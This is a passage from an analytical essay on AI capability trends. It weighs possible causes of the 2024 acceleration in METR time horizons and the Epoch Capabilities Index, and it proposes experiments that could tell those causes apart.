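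This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so most of the data can't be used to distinguish them. A sigmoid also keeps rising for some time after its steepest point. The ECI gives a first check. In Epoch AI's September data, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's 9 June score of 162.5, and by late August the record was 2.5 points below the trend. The record had also fallen below the trend in October 2025, by 3 points, but caught up within six weeks.

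Later results also show no plateau. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That counts against an immediate plateau, but a gradual slowdown would take longer to show. More usefully, the preprint suggests that steady growth in capability may depend on new sources of improvement appearing as old ones run out.

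### What changed in 2024

The growth of training compute has no matching break. If anything, compute grew slightly more slowly after 2023 than before.

Compute growth would have had to speed up greatly to cause the bend by itself. Capability growth rose by 0.337 units a year. With k at 0.168, the yearly growth factor of compute would have had to become 7.4 times as large (e^(0.337/0.168)), rising from 5x to about 37x a year. If compute kept growing 5x a year and k stayed the same, efficiency growth would have had to jump from about 1.6x to 12x a year. People would have noticed such a jump in compute growth, but efficiency estimates are too rough to rule out the jump in efficiency growth.

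Reinforcement learning is one plausible cause. Developers expanded it greatly around the time they introduced reasoning models, and most estimates of training compute cover it poorly. Another is inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a question. A model can score higher without further training if it works on a problem for longer. Epoch AI notes that both changes came within a few months of each other, so we can't use the timing to separate their effects.

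With either cause, the acceleration would probably be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if reinforcement learning drove the acceleration, the pace will depend on how long developers can keep expanding that training, probably not much more than a year. If longer answers drove it, as the philosopher Toby Ord believes, progress should also return to its earlier rate soon. A temporary acceleration would still leave a lasting gain, since two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven makes the horizon about ten times as long as it would otherwise have been.

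#### Tasks that suit training

The benchmarks may also exaggerate how general the acceleration was. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and benchmark designers prefer the same kind of task. METR's author points out that developers can train on anything a computer can grade, which makes it hard to build a benchmark that doesn't overestimate real-world performance.

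Time horizons have also grown fast outside programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, in software, science questions and mathematics contests, though a computer can grade all of these tasks.

Results on other kinds of work are weaker. In METR's November update, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Four months of data from one company are little evidence for or against a trend break in 2024.

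Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for a narrower bias by comparing models' capability on benchmarks that AI companies report publicly with their capability on benchmarks that companies don't report. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against companies tuning their models to particular tests. It doesn't address the broader concern, because the researchers didn't separate tasks that a program can check from tasks that it can't.

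#### A second acceleration

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again since late 2025. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

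Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index relies on easily checked tasks, that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

Public models don't show this second bend. The ECI record rose about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is clear only when unreleased models are included.

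Including them requires care with dates. Suppose a company releases each model three months after training it. If analysts date the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, 15 months of progress appears to have happened in the last 12, and a steady trend appears to accelerate by 1.25x. This error is too small to explain a 1.9x acceleration, but it would matter for a smaller one.

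### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the evidence needed to explain the 2024 bend would come from testing old and new models under the same conditions.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning | Gains large enough to account for the faster trend |
| More inference compute | Retest models from 2023 to 2026 with the same limit on compute per task | The bend shrinks or disappears |
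| Benchmarks that suit training | Have experts grade the same models on tasks that no program can check | Little or no bend on those tasks |
| An unusually slow 2023 | Test more models from before 2023 | Earlier growth as fast as growth since 2024 |

Outsiders could run the second and third tests on any model that is still available, but they would need to act soon because companies withdraw old models. METR could not retest several early models when it changed its suite. Only developers can run the first test on frontier models, though outsiders could try it on open models.

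Even without an experiment, it would help forecasters if developers disclosed how much compute they use for reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning began at 1% of pretraining compute and that share grew tenfold each year. The two would be equal after two years, and developers could then no longer expand reinforcement learning as quickly without cutting pretraining or using far more compute in total. If capability growth slowed at about that time, reinforcement learning would be the most likely cause of the earlier acceleration, but if capability kept rising at the same pace, some other input would have to be driving it.
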